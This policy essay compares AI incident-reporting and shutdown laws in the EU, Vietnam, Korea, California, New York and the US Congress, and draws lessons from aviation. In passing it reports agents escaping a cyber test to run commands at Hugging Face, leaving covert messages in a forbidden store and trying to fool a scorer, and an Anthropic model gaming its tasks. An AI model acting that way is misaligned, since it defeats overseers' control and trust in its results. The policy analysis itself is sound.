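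The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are further along. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns whether a model is available on the European market, so it is poorly suited to dealing with an agent that has escaped from a laboratory.

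Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer then sends an update every four weeks, files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the documents for at least five years.

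The Hugging Face breach might not have been covered by these rules, because it began in an internal OpenAI test. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a clause that exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The clause does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI had intended to isolate its test from the real world.

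### Stop powers in Vietnam and Korea

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly than any other national law in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension, recall or reassessment without waiting to see whether the company acts.

Since 2020, the head of any central government agency in Korea has been able to demand an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to shut down, so an agency might demand a shutdown from a company that has no quick way to carry one out. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how such a shutdown might work.

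### Reporting duties in the United States

California and New York require developers to report incidents but give nobody the power to stop a model. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

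New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators replaced its text in March 2026 with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws cover a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. They exclude deception during a test designed to bring it out. The other incidents on California's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. But OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated scorer during a test designed to measure hacking, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the laws cover this. That uncertainty probably explains why Newsom sought advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition.

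A broader bill is before Congress. Nathaniel Moran, the only cosponsor of Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on 25 June, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Like the Kill Switch Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover. A developer would then have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of several things had happened:

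- a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access without permission
- someone had stolen a model's weights or made a credible attempt to, or a model had tried to copy them out itself
- a model had shown that it could seriously help with cyberattacks or with weapons such as biological ones
- a model had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security
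- any of these had been likely, with serious risk to the public, and only luck or an outsider had prevented it

The last item is the most unusual because it covers harm avoided only by chance. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm, so an agent's failed attempt to disable a power station would not count. Under Moran's bill, the developer would have to report the attempt if it failed only because the station happened to be offline. The department would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours if a danger was imminent or continuing.

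Moran's bill also has a narrower exemption for tests than the Kill Switch Act. A developer could leave out behaviour only if a test designed to elicit it was the only cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in use. ExploitGym was designed to get models to hack its own targets, not Hugging Face, so the breach would probably have counted.

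A seven-day limit would have left little time in that case, but enough to be useful. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents were leaving one another messages in a software store they were not supposed to change, so the limit would have expired on 4 July, a week before the agents began running commands at Hugging Face. But the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so they might also have seen nothing to report. Even if they had reported the messages, someone in Washington would have had only a week to understand the warning and act on it.

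### Duties the laws leave out

The laws and bills cover five steps unevenly. A dash means that there is no general duty.

| | Stop | Log | Preserve | Report | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Stop button; deployer suspends use | Automatic logs, kept six months | No altering the system before informing authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | — |
| EU, general-purpose models | Commission can request withdrawal | — | Incident documents, five years (voluntary code) | From 2 days (voluntary code) | — |
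| California SB 53 | — | — | — | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | — |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | — | — | — | 72 hours | — |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | — | — | — | 7 days | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Four abilities; government order | — | Weights and telemetry, after an order | 15 days | — |

More than half the table's cells are empty. Every row has an entry for reporting, but none has one for restarting. Sobel's proposed British clause would fill that gap for data centres by setting conditions for reopening. China has the widest rule on preserving records when a system is stopped. Since July 2026, it has required providers of human-like AI companions to store the relevant records when they limit or stop their service because of a major security threat.

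The American laws and bills in the table require a developer to report what it knows, but none makes it keep detailed logs that it could use to investigate an incident. A developer could halt an agent, report within 72 hours that the agent had misbehaved for unknown reasons, and have nothing to add later. The deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitored less would have less to report.

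### How aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

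The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details, then remove anything that identifies the people involved. They send urgent hazards to whoever can fix them and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

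A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It has been fully independent of the regulator since 1975. It can demand evidence, publishes its findings, and recommends changes but cannot order them. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, and international rules make prevention, not blame, the sole purpose of an accident investigation.

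The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers and the government choose safety improvements by studying accident and incident data, reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% in the decade to 2008. Reporting alone doesn't explain the drop, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and after the 1974 crash the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. We can't tell from NASA's reports how much reporting contributed, because they are voluntary, and a rise in their number may mean more danger or more trust.

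The evidence that reporting leads to learning is stronger than the evidence for how much it does so. The 1974 case comes close to showing the link directly, since one airline knew about a hazard and passengers died on another airline that didn't.

Aviation has also had failures in which the information arrived in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, investigators published their preliminary findings within a month. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. In this case, safety required both the reports and a decision to ground the aircraft.

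### Which of aviation's conditions AI has

Advocates of AI incident reporting often look to aviation as a model. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from Carson's advocacy group, refers to NASA's aviation reporting system. Three conditions that made aviation's reporting useful are partly in place for AI, but no country has combined all three.

Protection for reporting is the most developed element, though it mostly covers companies. Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against it in court, and no government could use the information to regulate it or take enforcement action. Officials could still act to prevent a danger, and anyone who established the facts independently could still sue. In aviation, by contrast, immunity covers the pilot who made the mistake. The bill would give no comparable protection to an engineer who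 left a test environment connected to the internet, or to one who wanted to report an incident that managers preferred to keep quiet. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, raised the question of where a whistleblower would go. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers from retaliation.

AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. METR came closest to filling that role in the Hugging Face case, but it worked by invitation, on dates that OpenAI set and with transcripts that OpenAI selected. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department inspect records and issue subpoenas, but only to check whether a developer had obeyed the reporting rules, not to investigate why an agent had misbehaved.

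The law is least developed on sharing findings. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. It does not list teaching other developers, although authorities would pass reports to the Commission, which could share the lessons. Moran's bill lets agencies share reports with one another but provides no way to pass the lessons to other companies. A rival bill from the House science committee would do more to spread them. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme at the federal standards agency, with common definitions and a national database.

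### Early results

Official incident-reporting schemes have produced almost no results to judge. California's has run for eleven months, but the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York's scheme and European reporting on high-risk systems have not started. The AI Incident Database has collected reports for years, mostly from the press. Perez's study of it measured how often people stopped harmful systems, not whether anyone learned from the incidents.

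The best evidence so far that reporting leads to learning comes from a voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and within three days the search had revealed failures at Anthropic too.

If OpenAI had sent the same account confidentially to the Commerce Department and published nothing, Anthropic might not have looked. Other developers couldn't learn from two events at Anthropic until the company disclosed them in August. According to Perez, Anthropic undid part of a model's training in February after finding that the model was gaming its tasks, and in April it froze some of its training environments.

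### Cost, secrecy and under-reporting

Writing incident reports costs little for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, but it takes time from the people trying to contain the incident. A developer with one serious incident might have to report it to Brussels within two days, New York within 72 hours, Washington within seven days and Sacramento within 15, under four definitions of a reportable incident. If each first report took two people a full day, the four would take 64 hours of work, much of it by those same people. A shared form would save most of that time, as would accepting a short first report, which the EU and Moran's bill both do.

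Secrecy is a harder problem because an early report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Aviation handles this by keeping the original report private and publishing the lesson without names. This works less well for AI because so few companies are leading developers. In July, for example, readers would have known which developer was behind an anonymous account of 1,200 agents escaping from a cyber test. If developers expect the public to recognise them, a promise of anonymity won't persuade them to report, and protection from penalties will matter more.

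Moran's bill would bar the Commerce Department from using reports to bring an enforcement action, even if it received six about the same careless practice at one company. The department could use them "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk, but the company might argue that any order to change the practice was regulation. Pilots lose their immunity when a mistake leads to an accident. A similar limit on the bill's protection would let the government learn from near misses without excusing a company whose agents had done serious damage.

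Under-reporting is likely under any rules, since the developer decides whether an event qualifies. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies uneven judgments of what counts as "serious" as a key difficulty. A developer that reports conscientiously may also look more dangerous than one that reports nothing. Fines for failing to report deter a company only if someone can discover the failure. Moran's bill provides for fines of up to $2 million a day and gives the department power to inspect records, but inspectors would need the developer to have kept logs.

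### Measuring whether reporting works

The number of reports is a poor measure of how many incidents happen. Suppose 200 incidents happen in a scheme's first year and developers report 20% of them, or 40. In the second year only 100 happen, but developers trust the scheme more and report 60%. Reports rise to 60 even though incidents have halved.

An audit could estimate the share of incidents that goes unreported. Say developers report 40 incidents in a year, and auditors who haven't seen those reports find 30 in the developers' logs. If 12 of the 30 were also reported, developers are reporting about 40% of incidents, and the true total is about 100. The estimated total would be too low if developers and auditors both noticed mainly the obvious incidents. Repeating the audit each year would still show whether reporting was improving.

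To find out whether developers learn from incident reports, an agency would have to check whether the same faults recur. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble with tests that people believed were cut off from the internet. An agency could publish that lesson and have inspectors check ten developers' test environments for the same fault before publication and three months after. A drop from six developers with the fault to one would be encouraging, but some might have fixed it anyway. The agency could therefore compare the result with a similar fault it had not yet publicised. If that fault fell only from six developers to five, the larger drop in the first would probably be due to publication.

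A busy agency will always have a backlog of less urgent lessons, and it could run an experiment by choosing at random which to publish first. No agency should keep a dangerous flaw secret for the sake of such an experiment.
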